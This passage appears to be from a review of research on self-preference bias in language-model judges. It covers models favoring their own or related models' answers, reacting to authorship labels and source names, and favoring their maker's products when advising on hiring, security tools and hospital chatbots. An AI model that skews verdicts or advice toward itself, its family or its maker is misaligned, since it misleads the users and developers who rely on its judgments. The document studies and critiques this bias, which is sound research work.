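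The body of the paper finds that only 10.4% of the self-preference exceeds the control and attributes the other 89.6% to uncertainty. The abstract misleadingly suggests that almost all of the preference survived, because it describes 51% of examples as still significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass". The 51% also seems to count experiments, not examples. In the full results, 28 of the 54 combinations of a judge and a dataset remain significant at the 5% level, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

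The remaining difference is concentrated in the larger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the difference on factual questions rises with each increase in model size, from 2.8 to 19.3 points. On general requests, it rises from about zero for the three smallest Qwen models to 11.9 points for the 32B version.

Even these differences could overstate favoritism. Suppose a judge wrongly believes that the answer to a question is C. It will support its own answer, C, but it has no reason to support the other model's wrong answer, which may be D. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, programming and facts, the difference for Qwen2.5-32B stayed at about 12 points. It fell from 13 to 8 points for Qwen2.5-72B and rose from 4 to 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. The other eight judges showed no preference for their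 own version of the mistake. This is the study's best evidence that a few large models favor their own text for some reason beyond agreeing with its conclusion.

On news summaries, the result was the opposite, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voting for other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more often than for their own inferior summaries. This may reflect a difference in quality rather than a bias against their own work. The replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. A summary counted as inferior if GPT-5 preferred the rival one, so a newer model's inferior summary could still have been better than GPT-4's. Results like these count as reductions of more than 100%, so an average reduction near 90% doesn't mean that every judge keeps a tenth of its measured bias.

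### Whether reasoning helps

Chen and colleagues tested judges both when they gave a verdict immediately and when they wrote out their reasoning first. They also tested models trained to reason at length. The table shows how often the judges chose their own wrong answer over a right one, averaged over five judges.

| Subject | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% | 29% | 22% |
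| Facts | 66% | 54% | 49% |
| Programming | 52% | 32% | 11% |

The rate fell at each step for every judge in every subject. In mathematics, short reasoning meant roughly 100 to 240 tokens (words or pieces of words), and long reasoning about 800 to 1,500.

The long-reasoning column doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the researchers used different models for that test. These were versions of the Llama and Qwen models trained further on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They also wrote their own answers, so they got different questions wrong.

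Roytburg and colleagues repeated the short-reasoning test with their control and found the benefit inconsistent. They report that reasoning increased self-preference in Qwen models and on factual questions, but their tables show more benefit than this summary suggests. On factual questions, four of the five judges voted for their own wrong answers more often when they reasoned. But they also voted for other models' wrong answers more often, and the gap between the two rates fell for all five judges. Across the three subjects, the gap was smaller with reasoning in 11 of 15 cases.

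The clearest exceptions were in mathematics, where the difference rose from 9 to 19 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from −3 to 18 for Qwen2.5-14B. The runs with reasoning include several times as many wrong answers as the runs without it, so the two sets of results don't cover the same cases.

The disagreement is therefore narrower than it appears. Short reasoning usually reduces self-preference but can increase it, especially in mathematics. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test models trained to reason at length, the group in which Chen and colleagues found the lowest rates.

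### Answers of equal quality

Most questions people ask chatbots have no answer key. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for self-preference on such questions by comparing answers of about the same quality. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points.

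Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good answers from the others, judging each pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often the judge chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they took pairs of answers by two other models, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge chose the target both times.

Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answers 74% of the time, 31 percentage points above its baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answers 19% of the time, 23 points below its baseline of 42%.

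Given two answers of clearly different quality, seven of the 20 models picked the better one less than 80% of the time, and Yang and colleagues call those models' self-preference scores practically meaningless. Two of the seven, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, did little better than chance, which is odd because both are strong reasoning models. The prompt demanded a single letter as the answer, which may not have suited them. Of the other 13 models, six favored themselves by more than 8 points, four disfavored themselves by more than 8, and three fell in between.

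Subtracting the baseline corrects for judges that choose answers by their position, but it doesn't remove the effect of a judge's general taste in style, though the researchers argue that it does. Either answer in a pair by two other models could be the target, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. Subtracting it therefore can't correct for the possibility that every judge likes LongCat's answers. Finding an own-model premium would require comparing LongCat's verdicts on its own answers with other judges' verdicts on the same answers, as Żatuchin did for the blind choices.

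Matching the answers on quality offers some protection, since an answer that everyone likes should also get a high score. But GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, about twice the largest gap at which two answers counted as equal. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic matching on 80% of pairs. The researchers picked hard cases for this check, so the matching is probably better overall.

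The scores are therefore uncertain measures of favoritism. Still, nine of the 20 models scored below zero, which would be unlikely if models generally favored themselves. Ability also doesn't predict whether a model scores above or below zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both write and recognize good answers, but Claude scored −23 and DeepSeek +23.

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in four models that favored themselves. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Asking the judge to pick a winner on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) and then taking the majority cut the bias by 31.5% on average. More than half of that improvement came from LongCat.

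### Accepting corrections

A model that overrates its own work might also resist changing it, which would matter for the many systems where a model reviews its own drafts. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using requirements that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. They collected 85 drafts that broke at least one requirement. For each draft, they found an edit that fixed the problem without breaking another requirement, according to the program.

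The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from a different family also accepted or rejected the edit, but in a new conversation and without being told who had written the draft. The models that had written the drafts rejected 15.3% of the edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% interval −12.9 to 2.7), so the study found no sign that models are more likely to reject edits to their own drafts.

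Guey and Bougault point out a weakness in this comparison. Author models from all four families rejected between 14% and 18% of edits, but the models compared with them rejected between 9% and 44%. Strict comparison models could have hidden some of the author models' reluctance to accept edits. The researchers say they can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points.

In 38 of the 39 cases where authors did reject an edit, they pointed to a flaw in it instead of saying that they preferred the original. Some of these objections were probably fair. One author complained that an edit added the required name to a limerick but spoiled its rhyme scheme, which the program didn't check.

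The task involves little subjective judgment, since a text either contains the required word or doesn't. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would accept a better argument or a clearer paragraph in place of its own.

### Favor toward related models

Developers can avoid self-preference by never letting a model judge its own answers, but the judge may still favor other models from its own family. Awuni and colleagues tested four model families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, with two model sizes from each. Each family's judge compared answers from all four families, but no judge saw its own answers.

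The gap between a judge's support for its own family's answers and its support for other families' answers is a poor measure of bias because, like a count of wins, it also depends on how strong the answers are. By this measure, Qwen had a bias of 16 points and Yi had none, but Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's were the weakest. Across the four families, the measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the answers.

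Awuni and colleagues instead compare different judges' support for the same family's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, compared with an average of 54.4% from the other three judges. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, compared with 42.1% from the others. Both judges therefore favored their own family's answers by 7.6 points.

A little algebra shows why the measures differ. Let *b* be the strength of a family's answers relative to the average, and *g* the extra support they get from their own family's judge. Then:

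- comparing answers within one judge gives 4/3 × (*b* + *g*)
- comparing judges on one family's answers gives 4/3 × *g*

The 4/3 appears because the researchers define each effect so that it sums to zero over the four families. If one family is 3 points above the mean, the other three average 1 point below it, so the gap is 4 points. Only the comparison between judges removes *b*.

With the corrected measure, all four families favored their relatives, by an average of 6.7 points (3.4 for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma). These figures are probably too low because the study recorded more than half of the pairs as ties. The result held when the researchers adjusted for which answer human annotators had preferred, so quality differences that people can see don't explain it.

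A bias of 6.7 points is large enough to change a leaderboard. In the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a well-known ranking of chatbots, eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models were smaller than that.

Other studies found effects of similar size. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges check answers to health questions against lists of criteria. Gemma judges overrated Gemma models, and the small Gemma-4B overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points. Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or their family, which fits their low score in Awuni and colleagues' study. The bias was smaller on criteria about following instructions, which are less subjective. Żatuchin also cites a study by Philipp and colleagues that used physicians' ratings as the standard. Judges in that study gave related models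 an extra 6.6 points in the GPT family and 11.5 in the Gemma family.

Developers often train a new model on answers written by an existing one, sometimes one from another company. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that each judge they tested favored models trained on its own output. The bias was stronger when the trained model was smaller and for certain types of question, and the researchers say it is hard to detect, especially on subjective questions. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore not enough to make it independent. The developer would also need to know which models wrote the training data, and companies don't always publish that.

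### How far the results apply to newer models

The best-controlled studies used old models. Chen and colleagues and Awuni and colleagues tested judges released mainly in 2024, and the newest judge in Roytburg and colleagues' study was Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025. Guey and Bougault deliberately chose mid-tier models because the best models break the requirements too rarely to provide enough drafts. Among these studies, Yang and colleagues used the most recent judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from late 2025, but their measure doesn't separate self-preference from the general appeal of a model's answers. In the peer-review experiment with models from 2026, the DeepSeek reviewer showed no unusual favor toward papers by DeepSeek models, but this result covers only one reviewer and one kind of text.

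Extrapolating from the older models is difficult because two trends have opposite effects. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models had a stronger preference for their own wrong answers, even after the control. But larger models also give fewer wrong answers, so they have fewer chances to choose one over a better answer. On questions with a right answer, this lower error rate could keep the total harm small. It is much less reassuring for open-ended questions, which have no answer key and on which even the best models can differ in quality.

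## Why models prefer such text: familiarity, recognition and labels

Researchers have proposed three explanations for these preferences. Models may give higher ratings to text whose wording is familiar to them, they may favor text they recognize as their own, or they may react to a label naming the author. More than one of these could be true, but they apply to different cases. Familiarity could lead a model to favor another model's prose, whereas recognition can only help text that a model takes for its own. Labels can't explain the results of tests that had none, such as the one with product listings.

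### Familiarity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a particular language model. As the model reads, it gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity combines the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the three words of "shut the door" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. Their product is 0.16, so the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.16, or about 1.8. If the text is "shut the wardrobe" instead, and "wardrobe" has a probability of only 0.005, the perplexity rises to about 7.9. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing each word from about eight equally likely ones. A model writes by picking likely tokens, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for it.

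Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether judge models favor low-perplexity (less surprising) text more than people do. They used 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with two models' answers and a person's verdict on which was better. They grouped the pairs of answers by difference in perplexity, then compared the judge's choices with people's in each group. Four of the six small open models they tested favored the less surprising answer more strongly than people did, and so did several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models.

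They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. For four of the six models, the judge chose its own answer about as often as it chose another model's answer with the same advantage in perplexity. This suggests that the judges were responding to familiar wording, whichever model wrote it.

The evidence has gaps, however. GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference in the study, but the researchers couldn't calculate its perplexity because OpenAI doesn't release the necessary probabilities. One of the small models, oasst-pythia-12b, strongly favored low-perplexity text and assigned lower perplexity to its own answers than to other models' answers, yet it slightly underrated its own. If familiarity were enough to cause self-preference, this model should have shown it. The study is also correlational, so judges may be responding to other features of low-perplexity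 answers.

GPT-4's own score could overstate its bias. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer, and Wataoka and his co-authors take the difference, 0.52, as its bias. But people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and many of their choices in the other 12% could be mistakes. Suppose GPT-4's answers were truly better in 95 of 100 pairs and people misjudged a tenth of all pairs. People would then prefer the other answer in 14 pairs and be right in only 4.5 of them. A perfect judge would agree with people in 32% of those 14 pairs and 99% of the other 86, so it would score 0.67 despite having no bias.

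Familiarity seems to explain only part of judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined a judge model that compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge also favored English answers over Chinese ones when the difference in perplexity was the same.

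*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain a model is about the next token as it reads. All five models in one comparison were less uncertain on their own text than on any other model's. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion, where uncertainty was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower. That is equivalent to choosing among 10% to 33% fewer equally likely next tokens. This fits the finding that larger Qwen models more strongly preferred their own wrong answers.

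### Rewriting the answers

If judges like familiar style, putting both answers into the same style should reduce self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* tested this, measuring self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus their "gold" win rate, which comes from the verdicts of other strong models.

The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in either an "attractive" or a humorous style. In the table, "base" means a model without the later training that turns it into a chatbot.

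| Judge | New style | Excess before (points) | Excess after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, chat | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The excess fell in every case, by 30% to 62%, so style seems to matter. But the drops for the two large models amount to fewer than ten of the 500 questions, and the gold verdicts matched human verdicts on only 74 of 100 pairs. The clearest result comes from the small Llama base model, which few people would use as a judge.

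Training the models on the same data also seemed to reduce the excess. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B had excesses of 2.1 and 1.1 points after the researchers trained them on one set of conversations, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the developers' chat versions.

The excess was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B but only 2.1 for the 14B version. Familiarity alone would predict the opposite, because a larger model's own text is especially predictable to it. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that tiny models are poor judges, since Roytburg and colleagues traced most measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty.

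Rewriting also can't separate familiarity from recognition. A new style makes an answer less familiar to the model that wrote it, but it also removes clues the model might use to recognize it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) has the same problem. Replacing just two words with synonyms made judges worse at recognizing their own answers and less likely to choose those answers when they were wrong. The judges may no longer have recognized the answers, or they may have been put off by words they wouldn't have chosen.

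These experiments mostly compared models' answers with each other, so they don't directly explain why models prefer model-written text to human text. Familiarity is still a plausible explanation. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) notes that many programs for detecting AI-written text rely on perplexity, which only works if such text is more predictable to models than human writing. A direct test would check whether models still prefer a chatbot's product listing when the seller's listing has equally low perplexity.

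### Recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed that models favor their own text because they recognize it. They use "self-recognition" to mean only that a model can tell its own text from other text, without assuming that it has any concept of itself.

Researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B summarize 2,000 news articles that also had human-written summaries. The models then saw pairs of summaries and answered either "which did you write?" or "which is better?". GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at picking out its own summaries. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, using 500 articles, and both became more than 90% accurate. The better a version of a model was at recognizing its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was close to linear.

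Two larger studies found no reliable self-recognition in models without such training. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) asked ten models to write "security questions" whose answers would help them identify themselves, such as a request to invent a creature with three powers. Each model then had to find its own answer among two, three or five. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude's only 30% of the time. Weaker models consistently picked stronger models' answers as their own. The pattern barely changed when the models were asked which answer they preferred, which suggests that they had been choosing the best answer even when asked to find their own.

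*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Given a text and a list of the ten possible authors, the models named the right one 10% to 11% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. Some errors had little to do with style. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out as the author by claiming that GPT-5 hadn't been released yet.

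*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) largely explains the disagreement. Across up to 21 models, models recognized their own writing better when comparing two texts than when judging one alone, and their accuracy varied with the kind of text. They also tended to claim whichever text seemed better as their own. In paired comparisons, a model's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points it scored above the other writer on a public leaderboard, and it fell below chance when the other writer was much stronger.

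But quality doesn't fully explain how models pick out their own text. When St. Amand and colleagues estimated accuracy against a writer of equal rank, 21 of 23 judge setups scored above 50%, 17 of them clearly above. Many models therefore have a modest ability to recognize their own text, though tests that ignore quality exaggerate it.

### Whether the training experiments show cause

If training a model to recognize its own text also increases its self-preference, that is better evidence that recognition causes self-preference than a correlation between models without this training. Panickssery and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. They trained models on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and these models showed the same linear relationship between recognition and self-preference. They also checked whether training had improved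 the models' summaries, and it hadn't.

The two questions were very similar, which weakens this evidence. In both, the model saw an article and two summaries and answered "1" or "2". Training it to choose its own summary when asked about authorship could have taught it to give the same answer when asked about quality. Recognition and preference would then rise together without one causing the other. The vowel and length results don't rule this out, because anything that affects how a model compares two summaries could affect both answers. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments support the causal explanation but don't fully establish it.

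In a better test, St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim text by Qwen 3 30B as its own, then had it rank many models' answers to everyday requests. Qwen's answers rose by an average of 1.14 places. When they trained Qwen to claim the text of the larger GPT-OSS 120B, that model's answers rose by 0.33 places. Each judge gave higher ranks to the model whose text it had learned to claim, so a general improvement in telling styles apart can't explain the result. A habit of answering "1" or "2" is also a less likely cause, because the final task was a ranking.

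The results were less consistent when the researchers trained models to recognize their own text. GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by as much as 0.76 places and Qwen by as much as 0.45, but Llama 3.1 8B moved its own down in five of seven training conditions. The effects were largest when the training resembled the judging task, so the judges might have just learned to pick a certain style whenever they compared texts. One way to test this would be to train a judge to identify the same texts as the work of "Author B", with no mention of itself. If its preference moved just as much, recognizing the texts as its own would not be needed to explain the change.

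Even a clean result would show only that training in recognition can produce self-preference, not that ordinary models' self-preference arises that way. The best evidence on models without such training comes from *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which split judges' verdicts on their own outputs by whether the judges recognized the outputs as theirs. On programming tests, when nine open models recognized their own failing code, they wrongly passed it 1.88 times as often as unrelated models' failing code, compared with 0.72 times when they didn't recognize it. The gap was smaller on health questions (1.01 against 0.78) and on following instructions (1.16 against 1.09). Perceived quality could still explain these gaps, since a judge that mistakes bad code for good code may both pass it and identify it as its own.

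The same study's results provide a partial check on whether familiar wording explains self-preference. Among the least surprising quarter of outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 in programming, so familiar wording may not account for all the self-preference there. The ratio was close to 1 on the other two tests.

### Labels that say who wrote the text

A judge can learn from a label who wrote a text, whether or not it could have recognized the author. Panickssery and colleagues also added true or false labels to their summaries. On one of the two sets of news articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to favoring the other summary when it was labeled as theirs. The labels had no clear effect on the other set, or on Llama 2.

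In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated labels from prose more completely. They gave ten recent models a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters, and asked each model 30 times to choose 20 that would make a good story. The models wrote nothing, so writing style could not identify which model had chosen a set, but each model had characteristic choices. A simple program could identify the model from its choices 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

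The ten models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 on originality, depth, coherence and how well they would work as a story. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own sets a higher average. But nearly every judge gave high scores to the sets chosen by Kimi K2.6, the model with the largest apparent self-preference. Chae and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to adjust for the quality of each model's choices and how strictly each judge scored. The remaining self-preference was 0.18 points, and it fell to 0.003 after they excluded two judges that gave almost every set the same scores.

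When the researchers kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them, they found no significant average preference, but individual judges differed widely in both directions. The lack of an average preference is consistent with the familiarity explanation, although Chae and colleagues suggest it might refute it. Perplexity depends on wording, so if models prefer familiar prose, self-preference should disappear when they all choose from the same sentences instead of writing their own.

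For the labeled test, the researchers matched 40 pairs of sets for each judge. Each pair contained one of the judge's own sets and one of another model's, and the two had scored almost equally in the blind test. The judge saw one set at a time, described either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", and the description was false half the time. The table gives the judges' unadjusted average preference in the blind test and how far each label moved their scores from the blind scores.

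| Judge | Own sets minus others, blind | Shift with "your own" label | Shift with "another model" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
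| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

All ten judges scored sets higher when labeled "your own" than when labeled "another model", by 0.43 points on average. Who had actually chosen the set made almost no difference (0.02 points). Even Grok and the smaller Qwen, which had scored their own sets below other models' in the blind test, favored sets labeled as their own. The judges are current or recent models, so the effect isn't limited to models from 2023.

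The effect was weaker and less uniform for research proposals. On a scale of 1 to 10, the "your own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12, whereas simple self-favoritism would have raised all three. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) also reports that the label's effect depended on the document. For example, Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 points higher when the label named a rival model.

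Chae and colleagues didn't label any work as human-written, so their experiment doesn't show whether models favor work labeled as AI-made over work labeled as human. The little evidence on that question suggests that they favor the human label. Chae and colleagues cite a study by Marioriyad and colleagues in which judges most favored work labeled as an expert's, then a human's, then a language model's. People have a similar bias. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reviews research showing that readers find identical articles less trustworthy when they are labeled as machine-written.

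### Named sources

Labels can also carry a reputation. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and several smaller open models, to choose the better of two news stories or papers that had the same meaning but named different sources. The models often had strong preferences, and those that did largely agreed with each other. Some of these preferences were sensible. For example, models chose a paper labeled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but 19% of the time when it was computer vision.

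Other preferences are harder to defend. Khan and colleagues tested models on real coverage of 3,855 news events and found that swapping the names of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets noticeably changed which articles the models picked. Telling the models not to favor any source barely reduced the skew and sometimes made it worse. The researchers couldn't find the cause. They checked how often each outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in large collections of training text, but this didn't explain the rankings.

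Source names can outweigh the quality of the options. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) had twelve models search for products, hotels and papers on a user's behalf. When an item from a favored source met one fewer requirement than an item from a disfavored source, the models still chose the worse item about two thirds of the time. They almost never chose the worse item when it came from the disfavored source. Hiding the source weakened the preference. So did supplying details the listing had left out, which suggests that models partly use the source to fill in missing information.

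### What each explanation predicts for advice

Suppose a bank manager asks a chatbot to compare a proposal to keep the bank's loan officers with a proposal to approve loans automatically.

If recognition drives the preference, the chatbot will favor whichever proposal it wrote or mistakes for its own. That could matter when a manager asks it to compare its earlier plan with a colleague's alternative. The chatbot would favor automation only if its earlier plan did. Recognition also can't explain why models so strongly prefer each other's prose, which is the larger effect in the blind choices.

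The effect of labels depends on what the manager tells the model. Saying "you wrote this one" could raise a proposal's score regardless of what the proposal recommends, while saying that an AI wrote it might lower the score. A well-known software company's name on the automation proposal could help it, just as a favored shop's name helps a product. That would be a preference for the company's reputation, and a respected consulting firm's name on the other proposal could cancel it out.

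A preference for familiar prose would favor whichever proposal reads more like a chatbot's writing, whether or not it recommends automation. If the loan officers used a chatbot to draft their case and the software team wrote its own, the preference would work against automation. It could favor automation overall if people who propose automation are also more likely to write with chatbots. That seems plausible, but these studies didn't measure it, and the effect would disappear once everyone used chatbots to write.

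## Models rating products of their own maker

A company's name can sway a model's choices, and sometimes that company made the model. For example, a manager might ask ChatGPT whether to buy software that runs on an OpenAI model or a competing product that runs on Google's. A preference for OpenAI might affect the answer even if both descriptions are equally well written and a preference for familiar prose plays no part.

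### Pairing model names with good and bad words

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025, revised 2026) reports the most extensive experiments on this question. The first uses a word-pairing task modeled on psychologists' tests of people's unspoken attitudes. A model is given eight pleasant words, such as "love" and "success", and eight unpleasant ones, such as "war" and "failure". After each word it must write one of two model names, such as GPT or Gemini. A model scores 100% if it gives its own name to every pleasant word and the rival's to every unpleasant one, and should average 50% if it has no preference.

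On the public chat websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 87% and 98%, depending on the rival. The researchers then repeated the test on GPT-4o through its API, which developers use to send text to a model from their own programs, and it scored 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini.

The difference came from the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company puts before the user's first message. ChatGPT's system prompt begins with a statement that the model is ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI. GPT-4o had no such line when accessed through the API, and it couldn't reliably name itself. When the researchers asked which version of Claude it was, it usually answered that it was based on Claude 2.0.

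Adding that one line through the API brought GPT-4o's score back up to 94% against Gemini and 91% against Claude. When the line falsely told GPT-4o that it was Gemini or Claude, it gave nearly all the good words to the rival, and its score fell below 1%. The effect was less extreme for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it that it was Claude cut its score from 89.5% to 11.8%, but telling it that it was ChatGPT left the score near an even split. The reversal also occurred with "Kingo", an invented model whose name the models couldn't have learned to like from their training text.

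These scores exaggerate how strongly the models favor themselves. In 240 conversations through the API without the identity line, GPT-4o favored GPT over Claude 120 times, favored Claude 118 times and tied twice. In most of these conversations, it picked the same favorite for nearly all 16 answers, so the answers are more like one choice repeated 16 times. A score of 94% shows that the identity line reliably decides that choice, but not how much better the model rates itself.

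One of the two other explanations Lehr and colleagues considered is priming, in which merely mentioning ChatGPT makes the model favor it. If priming were the cause, telling the model "You are not ChatGPT" should also make it favor ChatGPT. With one wording, however, GPT-4o scored 42% when told it wasn't ChatGPT and 77% when told it wasn't Gemini. Four of the six comparisons went in this direction and two went weakly the other way, so priming may play a small part.

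The other explanation is that a model told it is ChatGPT plays the part of a loyal product. To test this, the researchers added an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". GPT-4o's score against Gemini fell only to 83.5%, and Gemini's score against GPT didn't change. When they replaced the names with pronouns and removed the system prompt, both models still paired "me" with good words and "they" with bad ones, which the researchers take as evidence of an underlying association between self and good.

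These controls are less convincing than the one for priming. The request for neutrality came right after the line that assigned the role, and it didn't cancel that role. People's writing probably also links "me" with good words, so a model could repeat that pattern without applying it to itself. The distinction matters little to a buyer, because the chatbots people use normally come with an identity line.

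The word-pairing results also held for Qwen3, DeepSeek v3.2 and Mistral Large 3, and more weakly for Llama 3.3. They extended to the models' makers, with GPT-4o pairing OpenAI with good words when told it was ChatGPT, and Google with good words when told it was Gemini. But GPT-4o favored Google's chief executive over OpenAI's whichever model it was told it was, so a model's existing associations with a name can outweigh what the prompt says about its identity.

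### A job candidate, a security product and a hospital chatbot

The researchers then asked for advice in three made-up business situations. In one, a marketing firm is considering an applicant who thinks one AI model will change the world and another is overrated. In another, a software firm is considering a security tool whose maker says it chose one model over a rival for its better reasoning. In the third, a hospital wants to know how safe a chatbot for patients would be, and a sales representative says the chatbot is good because of the model it uses.

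GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered several questions about each case on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers swapped the names of the advising model and a rival in the description, so that the same applicant or product was sometimes aligned with one and sometimes with the other. Each advising model faced two rivals in each situation and was given either its real name or the rival's, for 24 tests in all.

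In 20 of the 24 tests, the adviser gave significantly higher ratings to the option aligned with the identity it was given. But half the tests used a false identity, which a commercial chatbot would rarely have, so the table shows the two halves separately. Each figure is the rating of the option aligned with the adviser's real name minus the rating of the option aligned with a rival, averaged over the two rivals.

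| Adviser | Case | Told its real name | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Job candidate | +0.18 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o | Security product | +0.14 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | Hospital chatbot | +0.20 | −0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Job candidate | +0.08 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Security product | 0.00 | −0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Hospital chatbot | −0.10 | −0.35 |

Under its real name, GPT-4o favored the option aligned with itself in all six tests, by an average of 0.17 points. Gemini did so in only two of six, both about the job candidate, and its average was about zero. Gemini rated a hospital chatbot powered by Claude as 0.14 points safer than one powered by Gemini, and this gap grew to 0.38 points when the identity line told Gemini that it was Claude.

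Lehr and colleagues also report that the models favored the self-aligned option 65.6% of the time. This figure is the chance that a randomly drawn rating of the self-aligned option is higher than a randomly drawn rating of the other. The models didn't choose between the two, because each conversation described only one. In the tests that used real names, the figure drops to just under 60% (about 69% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini).

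Most of the gaps were under a quarter of a point, yet the study describes many of them as statistically large. It measures them with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the individual ratings:

d = (average rating of A − average rating of B) / standard deviation

GPT-4o, told that it was ChatGPT, rated the GPT-powered security product 5.71 on average and the Claude-powered one 5.55. The gap is only 0.16 points, but GPT-4o's ratings of the same product varied by about the same amount from one conversation to the next. Dividing the gap by that variation gives an effect size (d) of 0.98, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. If the ratings had come from people whose scores varied by a full point, the same gap would have given a d of 0.16, which counts as very small.

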